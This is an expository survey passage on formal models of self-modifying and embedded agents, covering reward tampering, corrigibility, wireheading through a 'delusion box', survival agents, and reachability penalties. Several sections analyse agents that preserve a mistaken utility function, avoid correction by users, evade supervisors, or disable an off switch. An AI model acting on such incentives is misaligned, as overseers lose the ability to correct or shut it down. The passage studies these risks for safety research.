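The utility model swaps whole utility functions, and only the agent can do the swapping. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe something closer to a trainable system. Their reward function has parameters Θ_t, which change from step to step with probabilities

P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t, Θ*, S_t, A_t)

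Here S_t is the state of the world, A_t is the agent's action, and Θ* is the parameters the user intends. The pair (S_t, Θ_t) is an augmented state in which the reward parameters Θ_t play the role of c. Both the agent and the user can change Θ_t. The agent receives the reward R(S_t; Θ_t), while the user wants it to earn R(S_t; Θ*).

In one example, an agent in a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. One parameter sets the reward for each rock and another sets the reward for each diamond, and both can be +1 or −1. If the agent steps on a parameter's tile, that parameter flips. If the agent visits the user's tile, the user sets both parameters correctly.

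An agent can respond to this set-up in three ways:

- A standard reinforcement learner maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), whatever Θ_t becomes. It sets both parameters to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds alike.
- A second agent scores every future state with its current parameters and foresees that later parameters will govern its later actions. It avoids both the user and the parameter tiles, and gathers rocks.
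- A third also scores the future with its current parameters, but plans as though it will keep pursuing them whatever happens. It has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the parameter tiles, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds.

These correspond closely to the hedonistic, realistic and ignorant agents. But the realistic design, which looked best in the chess example, now preserves a mistaken utility function, while the ignorant design gives the user what he wants. The results differ because the chess player started with the right utility function. An agent that doesn't anticipate how a change will affect its behaviour won't resist correction or guard against damage, so a designer has to decide whether allowing correction or preventing damage matters more.

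The 2019 analysis also breaks modification independence into three assumptions. The reward parameters may affect the world only through the agent's actions, must not carry information about how the world will change, and must not themselves be rewarded by the agent's reward function. Under all three, a realistic agent's only possible reason to influence its parameters is to preserve them. An ignorant agent has no reason to influence them at all, even without the assumption about information.

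Each assumption can fail in practice. An agent might alter its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate, or because the user's reaction would reveal something useful. The analysis covers only incentives, so it doesn't rule out accidental changes.

One alternative is to make the agent pursue Θ* directly. The agent never observes Θ*, but can treat the user's corrections as evidence about it. Nothing in the model can change Θ*, so the agent can't improve its score by tampering with it. But the designer has to specify how the user's corrections relate to what the user wants. If that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

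*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead alters the goal. It proves that a particular transformation makes any goal in a certain class corrigible, meaning that an agent pursuing the goal accepts updates. Results like this address the realistic agent's main weakness, which Theorem 16 does not address.

### Which forecast a learning algorithm makes

A designer's choice of learning algorithm can determine whether an agent uses the realistic or the ignorant value function, though designers don't usually choose between the two explicitly. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study decision processes in which a supervisor, a fault or damage can make the action that occurs differ from the one the policy selected.

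Q-learning estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Langlois and Everitt prove that this estimate converges to the value the action would have if nothing ever altered the agent's actions. The agent therefore has no incentive to evade a supervisor, but it also doesn't learn to avoid damaging itself. Methods that test whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward account for such alterations, so agents trained with them can learn to avoid both damage and supervision.

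In a small test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent earns 50 points for reaching some gold, but there is a flask of whisky on the way. Drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so the agent moves at random most of the time. Q-learning still correctly treats walking straight to the gold as the best move after the whisky, but the agent will rarely make that move. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the same test for agents built on language models.

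Langlois and Everitt report that in earlier experiments Sarsa, which learns from the action it takes next rather than the best one, did take such changes into account. The earlier explanation was that Sarsa learns about the policy it is following, whereas Q-learning learns about a different one. Langlois and Everitt show that learning about its own policy isn't enough. A version of Sarsa that uses the action its policy intended, rather than the action that occurred, ignores modifications just as Q-learning does.

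### Agents that optimise imperfectly

Theorem 16 assumes a perfect optimiser. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens when the agent is only nearly perfect. They define an ε-optimiser as an agent whose choice is worth at most ε less than the best available. By step t, they prove, the expected loss from that point on can be as large as

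min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is the most that any agent could lose. The first comes from discounting. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)δ at the start, so the agent can accept it as long as this product is no more than ε. The permitted loss therefore grows exponentially until it reaches the maximum. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is 0.1 at the first step, about 0.26 at step 10, 2.1 at step 30, and the maximum of 10 from step 45 on.

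Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound. In their example, each policy in a chain chooses the next as its successor. The early policies take a good action worth 1, and the later ones take a bad action worth 0. With the numbers above, the first 44 policies take the good action and all the rest take the bad one, so the agent earns nothing from step 45 onward. The loss measured from the start is still only 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, which is within the allowance of 0.1.

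An agent that cannot modify itself could decline in the same way by counting its steps and stopping work at step 45. The two agents differ when the standard must hold after every history, not only at the start. The first policy in the chain meets this stricter standard because there are 44 good steps ahead whenever the agent is using it. The guarantee would last if the agent kept this policy, but the agent replaces it after one step. The second policy has only 43 good steps ahead, so it loses about 0.108 and fails the standard. This comparison is inferred from the paper's construction and is not spelled out there.

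The bound also applies only on average. In another of the paper's examples, the first percept is a rare one with probability ε(1 − γ), which is 0.01 with the same numbers. The agent adopts a successor that acts well after the common percept and loses everything after the rare one. (The paper's text swaps the two percepts, but the calculation works only as described here.) Valued from the start, the loss is 9 points, so the expected loss is 0.09. The agent may therefore accept a 1% chance of being useless from its second step onward.

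Setting ε to zero recovers Theorem 16 with a simpler proof. The theorem holds as originally stated, although Tětek and colleagues claim that it holds only "almost surely" (except on histories of probability zero) and that counterexamples to the stronger version are easy to find. Both papers define beliefs so that each of the finitely many percepts has a positive probability, so no finite sequence of percepts has probability zero. The exception would matter only for an agent that considers some percepts impossible, since it could adopt a successor that behaves terribly after one of them.

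Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous than imperfect optimisation. Tětek and colleagues also consider perfect optimisers with slightly wrong utility functions, beliefs or discount factors. These agents lose value, but the bound on the loss doesn't grow over time, because each agent chooses successors that are optimal by the same slightly wrong standard. If the utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2 out of 10. An error of 0.01 in the belief can cause a larger loss, up to about 1.65, because small prediction errors compound along a history.

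The exponential decline is a worst case, and a nearly optimal agent need not choose such a bad chain of successors. If its designers value the future as little as the discount factor implies, they lose at most ε. The decline matters to designers who discount only to make planning manageable and still care how the agent behaves at step 45. By then the agent may have no reason to repair itself, and Tětek and colleagues assume that no operator can repair it.

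## Models in which the environment stores, rewrites or computes the agent

Everitt and colleagues let the agent change its own code in any way, but assume that nothing else can change it. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already dropped that assumption in papers from 2011 and 2012. They use "environment" for everything outside the agent, including operators, other programs and hardware faults. Each successive model in their papers gives the environment more control over the agent.

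| Model | What the environment can do to the agent | What settles the next code | What runs the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable agent | Read its code | The agent | A device outside the environment |
| Rewritable agent | Read and write its code | The environment, after a proposal from the agent | A device outside the environment |
| Space-embedded agent | Read and write its code and memory | The environment, after a proposal from the agent | A device outside the environment |
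| Space-time embedded agent | Read, write and run all of it | The environment | The environment |

### An environment that reads the code

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) starts with an agent much like AIXI that can modify its own code, and an environment that can read the code but not change it. According to Hibbard's summary in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), at each step the agent adopts the program with the highest expected value, and fixed hardware runs that program.

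Read access lets the environment respond to the agent's code as well as its actions. This breaks modification independence, the assumption behind Theorem 16 that an agent's beliefs and utilities do not depend on which modifications it has made. Orseau and Ring explore the consequences with a thought experiment called the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, the agent is offered a higher reward than it could get any other way, but only if it permanently limits itself to a default action. A utility maximiser accepts, and if it was wrong about the offer, it is stuck with a very low payoff.

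In an invented version of this, the mower is in the shed, and a neighbour who can read its program offers two points per step, starting now, if it installs a program that stays put whatever happens. A mower that stays in the shed but keeps a program that could leave gets nothing. The neighbour could not tell these two mowers apart at that moment without reading their code. Accepting a genuine offer is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 points, and driving out to the lawn is worth 9. If the neighbour is lying, a mower that accepts stays in the shed and earns nothing. The mower should therefore accept if it thinks the probability that the offer is genuine is above 0.45. If it accepts a false offer, it can't recover, because its new program never changes anything and the environment can't rewrite that program.

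### An environment that rewrites the code

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) adds write access to the agent's code. The agent's action includes a proposed next program, and the environment returns the program that will run, which may differ from the proposal. For example, if a watchdog on the mower's disk reverses every edit, the commuter program can propose the camper program at every step and still never be replaced.

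The agent's starting program chooses the action with the highest value, where the value of action a after history h is

v(h, a) = Σ over (o, c) of ρ(o, c | h, a) [w · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))]

Here ρ is the agent's belief, o is the observation, c is the program that the environment returns, h′ is the history extended by this step, u is the utility function and w is the weight of the step. The action that the returned program would take is c(h′). The agent predicts its later behaviour from the program it expects to be running, and scores the result with its present utility function. This is the realistic forecast that Everitt and colleagues later defined, except that the agent no longer controls its successor.

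Ring and Orseau call such an agent mortal, because a change of code can leave it unable to pursue its utility function. They also define a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original program c₀. Its utility is 1 at each step where the environment returns c₀ and 0 otherwise, summed over a fixed number of future steps. It may explore to learn about dangers, but only as far as it expects to be safe.

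### Deleted for one step

Statement 5 of the paper concerns an environment that is both harsh and completely forgiving. If the agent takes action 1, the environment leaves its code unchanged. If the agent takes action 0, the environment deletes its code for one step and restores it on the next, whatever happens in between.

| Step | Code at the start | Action | Code returned | Survival agent's utility |
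|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c₀ | 1 | c₀ | 1 |
| 2 | c₀ | 0 | None | 0 |
| 3 | None | None | c₀ | 1 |
| 4 | c₀ | 1 | c₀ | 1 |

Ring and Orseau argue that once the survival agent considers this environment likely enough, it never tries action 0 again. If the agent plans 100 steps ahead, a single deletion lowers its total from 100 to 99, which is enough to make it avoid the action. It will then miss any later change in what action 0 does. For example, it would not find out if the environment stopped deleting programs and made action 0 the only defence against a permanent deletion.

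Every mistake is recoverable here, as learning theory usually assumes, but the agent still stops exploring because its utility function counts the time it spends deleted. An agent that cared only about running c₀ at step 100 would not object to being deleted at step 10. The environment restores the deleted program without any contribution from the program itself.

### When reward seekers behave like survival agents

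Ring and Orseau argue that an agent built to seek reward can end up acting like one built only to survive. Their argument uses a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent alter its observations before it receives them. Since the reward is part of the observation, a reward seeker can use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

An agent may be unsure whether such a box exists. Let P be the probability that it exists and r̄ the average reward the agent expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and possibly at lower values too. With an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is 2/3.

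Statement 6 adds the threat of rewriting, in a simple case. The environment can run only two programs, the reward seeker's original and a "simpleton". The simpleton always takes the same action, sets the box to output 0 and proposes itself as its own successor. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent can see the true reward alongside the false one, so it doesn't blind itself by using the box. They compare a reward seeker and a survival agent that both already know the environment. The original program sets the box to output 1, so the reward is 1 exactly when that program is running. The survival agent's utility function measures the same thing, so the two agents behave identically.

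The argument has a small timing error, because it scores the program that has just run, while the survival agent's definition scores the program the environment has just returned. A more important limitation is that the argument allows only two programs. Suppose the environment could also install a short program that sets the box to 1 and proposes itself. If the environment left both programs alone, a reward seeker would collect as much reward under this one as under its original, so it would have no reason to want the original back. The survival agent would score 0 until c₀ returned. A reward seeker therefore protects its old code only if it needs that code to keep receiving reward. Ring and Orseau present their claims as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems, though they think this one applies well beyond the special case.

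Ring and Orseau examine three other agents. An agent that seeks to predict its inputs also comes to resemble a survival agent, but making its inputs predictable hides the dangers it needs to watch for. A goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place and then use the delusion box, or pursue its goal without the box if that is less dangerous. A knowledge-seeking agent has to protect its code in order to keep learning, but survival alone isn't enough, because an intact agent can still fail to learn anything new. It also has no use for the box, which could only show it what it had chosen to see. For this reason, they think it may be the best basis for a general AI.

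### Agents whose code and memory are both exposed

The rewritable agent still has a reliable record of its past. In another model by Orseau and Ring, the environment can change the agent's memory but not its code. In their space-embedded model, it can change both, because the agent's policy π_t includes its code and everything it remembers.

Orseau and Ring build this model from one in which the agent controls its own successor. There, the agent outputs an action a and its next policy π_{t+1}, and then receives an observation o:

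V(π_t, h) = Σ_{a, π_{t+1}} π_t(a, π_{t+1} | o_{t−1}) Σ_o ρ(o | h, a) [γ_t u(h′) + V(π_{t+1}, h′)]

To embed the agent in space, they have it output only a proposal, π′, and let the environment produce π_{t+1}:

V(π_t, h) = Σ_{a, π′} π_t(a, π′ | o_{t−1}) Σ_{o, π_{t+1}} ρ(o, π_{t+1} | h, a, π′) [γ_t u(h′) + V(π_{t+1}, h′)]

The next policy has moved from the first sum, which covers what the agent decides, to the second, which covers what happens to it. In this model an agent can predict, for example, that people will update its code to give it new sensors. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI and the Gödel machine can't represent such a prediction, even in principle. An outsider could offer the Gödel machine new code with a proof that the code was better, but the machine would still decide whether to install it.

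Hibbard suggests a partial defence for an agent whose memory is exposed. If the agent also has a small store that nothing outside it can read or write, it can keep secret keys there and use them to compute authentication codes, short tags that reveal whether anyone has altered the exposed memory. The tags can't restore the original data.

Orseau and Ring show that when the environment can read an agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in all such environments. For any agent π, there is an environment that always gives a reward of 0 if it contains π's code and always gives 1 if it contains any other agent's. In that environment, π does worse than every other agent.

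The environment in this argument must store the agent's original code. If it checked only the current code, π could avoid punishment by changing a comment in its own file. Two programs that always choose the same actions can get opposite rewards. A guarantee for agents with readable code must therefore exclude environments that reward or punish a program for its text alone.

### From the space-embedded agent to the final equation

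Once the environment writes the agent's whole memory, it needs no separate channel for observations, because it can write them straight into π_{t+1}. It can also read any action directly from π′. Let h now be the record of all policies and proposals so far, including π_t. The value becomes

V(π_t, h) = Σ_{π′} π_t(π′) Σ_{π_{t+1}} ρ(π_{t+1} | h, π′) [γ_t u(h′) + V(π_{t+1}, h′)]

The factor π_t(π′), the probability that the current policy produces the proposal π′, is the only part computed outside the environment. A separate machine with unlimited speed evaluates it and hands over the result at once. Orseau and Ring's last step is to let the environment do this calculation too, so ρ(π′ | h) replaces π_t(π′). Both factors are now probabilities of what the environment does, and they multiply to give the probability of the pair:

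ρ(π′ | h) · ρ(π_{t+1} | h, π′) = ρ(π′, π_{t+1} | h)

Treating each pair as a single step and renaming it π_t gives the space-time embedded agent:

V(π_{<t}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_{<t}) [γ_t u(π_{1:t}) + V(π_{1:t})]

π* = the program π₁ of at most l bits with the highest V(π₁)

The symbols have these meanings:

- π₁ is the initial program, and π_t is the content of the agent's part of the environment at step t.
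- π_{<t} is the sequence from π₁ up to the step before t, and π_{1:t} is the same sequence with π_t added.
- ρ gives the probability of each possible next content, given the sequence so far.
- u scores the sequence so far on a scale from 0 to 1.
- γ_t is the weight of step t. The weights over all steps add up to 1, as they do with γ_t = 0.1 × 0.9^(t−1).
- V is the expected weighted utility of everything still to come.

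The equation defines V in terms of itself, but substituting the definition repeatedly turns it into a sum. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, writes the value as one expected total, which in the present notation is

V(π₁) = E[γ₂u(π_{1:2}) + γ₃u(π_{1:3}) + …]

He also simplifies the utility function so that it depends only on the current π_t. This is convenient, but it matters for reversibility because a restored program must then get the same score as one that was never changed, whereas u(π_{1:t}) can take the interruption into account.

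### What the final equation leaves out

The equation has no actions or observations, only a sequence of contents, and it has no time limit. In the model with a protected successor, the modeller had to choose a time limit, and a program that exceeded it produced a default action. In this model, the environment determines how much computation the agent gets, so a danger may arrive before a slow program works out how to avoid it. Since the hardware is part of the environment, the agent's actions can also change the machine that runs it.

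AIXI's value formula maximizes over actions at every step, but this one maximizes only over π₁. The environment then computes everything that follows from those bits, so the agent makes no later choices. Orseau and Ring conclude that whoever writes π₁ makes the only genuine choice, and they add that the programmers are part of the environment too.

The limit l remains because the best initial program might be infinitely long if nothing is known about the environment. Hibbard notes that the limit would be unnecessary in a finite environment. The limit applies only to π₁, and the environment can enlarge the agent afterwards.

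The equation also has no symbol for x, the state of the outside world. The latest contents alone may therefore fail the sufficiency test, so ρ has to depend on the whole sequence. Orseau and Ring allow the modeller to define ρ so that every π_t after the first covers the entire environment. The latest π_t is then a full augmented state (x, c), but it doesn't mark where x ends and c begins. They leave open which part of the computation is the agent, and what it means for the agent to die.

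Orseau and Ring's model avoids one difficulty faced by agents that reason about their own successors. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, warn that such reasoning can become inconsistent if it is too powerful, and can fail to approve obviously good changes if it is too weak. Orseau and Ring's equation ranks programs by how well they do, whether or not they reason about themselves.

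### A tape and a heart

In one of Orseau and Ring's two pictures of the model, the environment is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, and one of its tapes holds the agent. The machine uses this tape as ordinary working memory, with no special interface and no outside device to run what is written there.

The other is a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells whose colours encode π₁, and the surrounding cells may start in any state. A pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 as long as the pattern lasts. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart if they hit it. The best initial square is the one whose heart has the longest expected lifetime. If the square has enough cells, the best one may need to learn about its surroundings and react to them.

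This square does not have to represent the utility function, which belongs to the person comparing squares. The square may also move. The heart can drift away from its original cells, and the boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid can disappear soon after the start.

Some invented numbers show how the equation compares programs. Use the weights above and suppose that the heart survives each step with probability s and that nothing can rebuild it. The value is then

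V(π₁) = 0.1 × 0.9s/(1 − 0.9s)

A careless program with s = 0.9 scores 0.43, and a careful one with s = 0.98 scores 0.75. A heart that could never break would score 0.9, because the sum begins at the second step. If the surrounding cells rebuild a broken heart with probability 0.5 at each later step, the careless program's score rises to 0.76, slightly more than the careful program scores without repairs. A modeller who assumed that broken hearts stay broken would therefore badly underrate the careless program in a grid that repairs them.

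### Death as an absorbing state

Another way to add mortality to AIXI leaves its code outside the environment. AIXI's belief is a mixture of semimeasures, which are like probability distributions except that the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. The sum can fall short because some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing percepts. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If only two percepts are possible after some action, and the agent gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, it estimates a 10 per cent chance that the action will kill it.

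The missing probability contributes nothing to the expected reward, so death has a value of 0. Adding an absorbing state in which every reward is 0 produces the same behaviour. This state resembles the "end" state in the second reading of the discount factor, except that the agent's actions can affect its chance of entering it.

Martin and colleagues show that when the value of death is fixed at 0, adding the same number to every reward can change an agent from self-preserving to suicidal. In an ordinary decision process that never ends, this wouldn't change which policy is best. If an agent earns 1 point per step, survives each step with probability 0.9 and has a discount factor of 0.9, its life is worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, so it avoids death. Subtracting 2 from every reward makes life worth −5.3 while death is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death.

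They also show that the agent's belief in its own survival grows over time. In an invented example, an agent thinks its world is equally likely to be safe or to kill it with probability 0.5 at every step. After surviving five steps, the agent gives the lethal world a probability of only 1 in 33, even if that is the world it lives in. An agent can't learn from its own permanent death, but the program in Statement 5 can learn from its deletions because the history it receives on its return shows that it was gone.

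Modelling deletion as an absorbing state assumes that the agent can't come back. This suits an agent whose only copy is gone, but if an operator holds a backup, deletion isn't absorbing, and the modeller has to include the operator's possible response.

### Filling in the probabilities

Hibbard admires the space-time embedded model because it makes so few assumptions that it can describe any kind of embedding, but he objects that it provides no way to calculate ρ. Orseau and Ring's equation contains no observations and, unlike AIXI, no procedure for working out probabilities from them, so Hibbard argues that it can't be the basis of a solution. He proposes instead an agent that models itself, using formulas that a computer could in principle evaluate for both its predictions and its choices. Learning his model exactly takes an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the length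 of the history, so a real agent would have to approximate.

Orseau and Ring concede much of this. They write that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", the universe we live in. They also accept that for narrow AI their framework might look like a step backward from earlier work on agents with limited resources, because it hides the exchange of actions and observations and makes an agent's behaviour harder to reason about.

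They do suggest a candidate for ρ, a universal prior adjusted for everything we know about our world. Leuenberger builds on this by updating a prior that favours sequences with short programs on the agent's present state. No computer can evaluate this prior, and it covers every string of bits, most of which have nothing to do with minds. Hibbard's objection is therefore a sound criticism of a plan for building intelligent machines. It matters less to someone judging a particular modification, who can supply a small ρ for that case, as in the example of the heart.

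Wyeth and Hutter similarly doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful, though they accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness. They study a smaller change to AIXI, called joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions and its percepts with a single universal distribution, as if the same rules produced both.

This affects what the agent infers from its own decisions. Suppose the mower considers two explanations of its history equally likely. In one, the shed is open and the mower drives with probability 0.9; in the other, the shed is locked and the mower drives with probability 0.1. A joint predictor treats driving as evidence about the shed, so conditioning on that action raises the probability that the shed is open from 0.5 to 0.9, although driving doesn't unlock anything.

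Wyeth and Hutter prove that this kind of prediction can fail in a simple environment where each percept copies the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the correct percepts falls to zero as the sequence gets longer, whereas the probability that ordinary AIXI assigns to them never drops below some fixed positive value. The failure occurs only if an adversary chooses actions that no computer could generate, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions.

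They also find a partial remedy, which is to rescale the predictor's probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. The predictor then eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whoever chooses the actions. They expect that this won't extend to environments with randomness, but the question is open. Rescaling also has a drawback under Martin and colleagues' interpretation, because it removes the gap that represented the agent's chance of dying.

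*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents joint AIXI as an example of failure rather than a proposed solution. It adds that probably no procedure approximates joint AIXI from below, although one exists for every environment joint AIXI considers. When the agent interacts with one of those environments, the combined process may therefore fall outside the set of possibilities the agent can learn about. Joint AIXI's policy also remains fixed, so even an agent that predicted its own actions perfectly could not represent someone rewriting its program.

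A modeller can also embed only part of the agent in the environment. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from AIXI, describes a spectrum of partially embedded agents, and examines what each could tamper with to increase its reward.

Wyeth and Hutter favour reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers designed. It uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. This lets the agent include its own behaviour among the possibilities it considers, so it can learn about a world that contains it. A procedure can approximate such an oracle ever more closely, which makes reflective AIXI easier to approximate than AIXI is known to be. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how such an agent would treat repeated self-improvement.

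## Defining return when the policy is part of the state

The models of self-modification describe how an agent's code can change, but they don't define what recovering the old code would require. Research on safe exploration does define return, but for robots whose programs are not part of the state. Two of these definitions apply to the augmented state (x, c) with little change, but they don't specify who carries out the return.

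### Getting home with a set probability

A robot on unknown ground can rarely be certain of getting home, so Moldovan and Abbeel let the user choose a probability δ, called the safety level. A policy is δ-safe if the robot could get home with probability at least δ after a recall.

Their definition uses two policies. The robot leaves its home state s₀ and follows an outbound policy π_o until a recall time τ, when it is in some state S_τ. It then switches to a return policy π_r. The outbound policy is δ-safe if

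there is a π_r such that E_β E_{π_o}[Pr(reach s₀ | start at S_τ, follow π_r)] ≥ δ

The probability inside the brackets is the chance of getting home from wherever the robot is when it is recalled. The formula averages this chance over the robot's possible locations, and then over the robot's belief β about how the world works. If the robot is certain that its world is communicating, every policy is δ-safe.

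A single return policy has to work in every world the robot considers possible. Suppose a disk holds two recovery scripts, one that restores the old program and one that erases the backup, and the robot can't tell which is which. Each possible world has a return policy that works, but any policy chosen in advance works only half the time. Moldovan and Abbeel give a similar case to show why the definition can't just require a way back in each possible world.

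They also warn against averaging the worlds first. In an invented example, a restore command either always works or never works, with equal probability. In the averaged world it works on half of all attempts, so an agent that kept trying would eventually succeed with certainty, when its true chance of success is 0.5.

A designer cannot specify safety just by listing the safe states and actions. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a process in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state. An edit that a self-modifying agent makes to itself may therefore be recoverable under one plan but not another.

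Working out which policies are δ-safe is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve many other problems that have no known fast solution. The proof turns a logical formula into a decision process where the robot can leave a state only if the matching term in the formula is true, and it doesn't know which terms are true. The robot has some chance of getting home exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and checking whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

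The robot's uncertainty causes this difficulty. If the modeller knows the transition probabilities, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the highest and lowest chances of reaching a target, as *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes.

Moldovan and Abbeel's practical method still uses the averaged world, but subtracts a correction at each uncertain step. For the restore command above, their formula subtracts 0.5 per attempt and guarantees only that the chance of return is at least 0. In their grid experiments, the correction was about twice as large as necessary. With half the correction, the formula gives exactly 0.5 here. The method never overstates the chance of return, but it rejects some policies that are safe enough.

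They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so a crater could trap it. They measured exploration by how much it reduced the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the rover's height map.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
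| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover did worst because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the averaged world without the correction did as badly, even with a required level of 0.98.

### Reachability as a penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, discourage irreversible damage instead of forbidding it. They define the reachability of state y from state s as

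R(s; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps from s to y under policy π. If the agent never gets there, γ^N counts as 0. With γ = 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

A simple penalty for being in s when the baseline state is s′ would be 1 − R(s; s′). This reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase has no further reason to spare the others. Relative reachability instead compares access to all n states:

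d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ_y max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

One of the paper's examples has two vases, each intact or broken, which gives four states. Breaking the first vase makes two of the four unreachable, for a penalty of 1/2 when γ = 1. By the same formula, the penalty for breaking both is 3/4. A disk with two archived versions of a program has the same structure, so the penalty would be 1/2 for deleting one version and 3/4 for deleting both.

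Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties in small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to move a box, and putting it back would leave the agent on the wrong side of it. The simple penalty was therefore at its maximum whichever way the agent pushed, so the agent took the shortest route, which jammed the box in a corner. With relative reachability, the agent took a slightly longer route that left the box movable.

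The baseline also matters. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent that measured relative reachability from the starting state took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it was irreversible. If the state includes the agent's code, an operator's update could also count as irreversible damage, and the agent would have a reason to block it. Krakovna and colleagues tested whether agents would disable an off switch, but not whether they would block an update to their code. None of the penalties measured from the starting state led an agent to disable the switch, but the version of relative reachability in the formula above did when the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

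The paper's preferred baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. This baseline avoided the mistakes in the sushi and box tests, but the paper has no results for it on the off switch test. The exact measure requires computing reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical beyond small grids. Learned estimates of reversibility are one way to avoid that calculation.

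### Who brings the old code back

Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of return uses "there is a π_r", and Krakovna and colleagues' uses "max over π", so both allow any policy to be used for the return. This is reasonable for a rover, since its operators can send it a return policy when they recall it. But a successor follows its own policy, as the mower followed the camper program after installing it.

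To separate these cases, let T be the target set, the augmented states that count as having returned, and let H be the deadline, which may be infinite. Let ω be a rule for what outside parties do. Starting just after the modification, define

R(π, ω) = Pr((x, c) enters T within H steps | the agent's actions follow π, outsiders follow ω)

The return probability then has three versions, where ω₀ means that nobody outside intervenes:

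| Who can act | Return probability |
|---|---|
| A free controller | F = max over π of R(π, ω₀) |
| The successor | S = R(π_c, ω₀) |
| The successor, with an outside party | O = R(π_c, ω) |

Here π_c means that the code in force at each step chooses the action. If the mower in the fenced garden has installed the camper program and a restore command is available, F is 1 and S is 0. If the owner checks the mower every evening and reloads the commuter program, O is 1.

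No paper sets out these three quantities together, but their order is easy to derive. The successor's behaviour is one of the policies the free controller could choose, so S ≤ F. This holds even if the successor modifies itself again, because π may depend on c. *J-P* (2024), a technical report on decision processes, also defines the minimum probability of reaching a target, which corresponds to a successor that does all it can to prevent the return. The probability for any actual successor lies between the minimum and the maximum.

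If the outside party never makes return less likely, then S ≤ O, but an operator who tidies the disk may delete the backup. Either F or O can be larger. If the new program crashes on startup, the free controller has no action to choose and F is 0, but an operator with a copy can still restore the old code. For a running camper that nobody watches, F can be 1 while O is 0.

A modeller may also want to combine the free controller with the outside party:

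J = max over π of R(π, ω)

J is never below O, and it is at least F if the outsiders only help. A high J doesn't show that the return will happen, because J is still calculated as if the successor will take the best possible actions.

Replacing the free controller with a known successor removes the search for a return policy, but the worst case in the hardness proof remains. A successor that tries exits at random has some chance of getting home exactly when the formula has a solution, so deciding whether that chance is above zero is still NP-hard. A modeller who needs only a rough estimate can sample possible worlds from the belief and simulate the successor in each one.

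### What counts as the old agent

The target set T determines what the return probability measures. The table gives four choices of T for a mower that used to run the commuter program.

| Target set | What has to match | A case that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Code and world | Both c and x | The original commuter file runs in the shed, as it did before |
| Identical code | c, bit for bit | The original file runs, but the mower is in the pond |
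| Identical behaviour | The chance of each action in every situation | A rewritten program makes all the same choices |
| Equal performance | The value the agent can expect | A different program earns as many points |

With everything else fixed, enlarging the target set can't lower the return probability. The four sets grow from top to bottom of the table if c alone determines behaviour and the modeller measures performance from a fixed starting point. If the modeller instead measures performance from the agent's current position, this order no longer holds, because the original commuter program achieves nothing when the agent is at the bottom of the pond.

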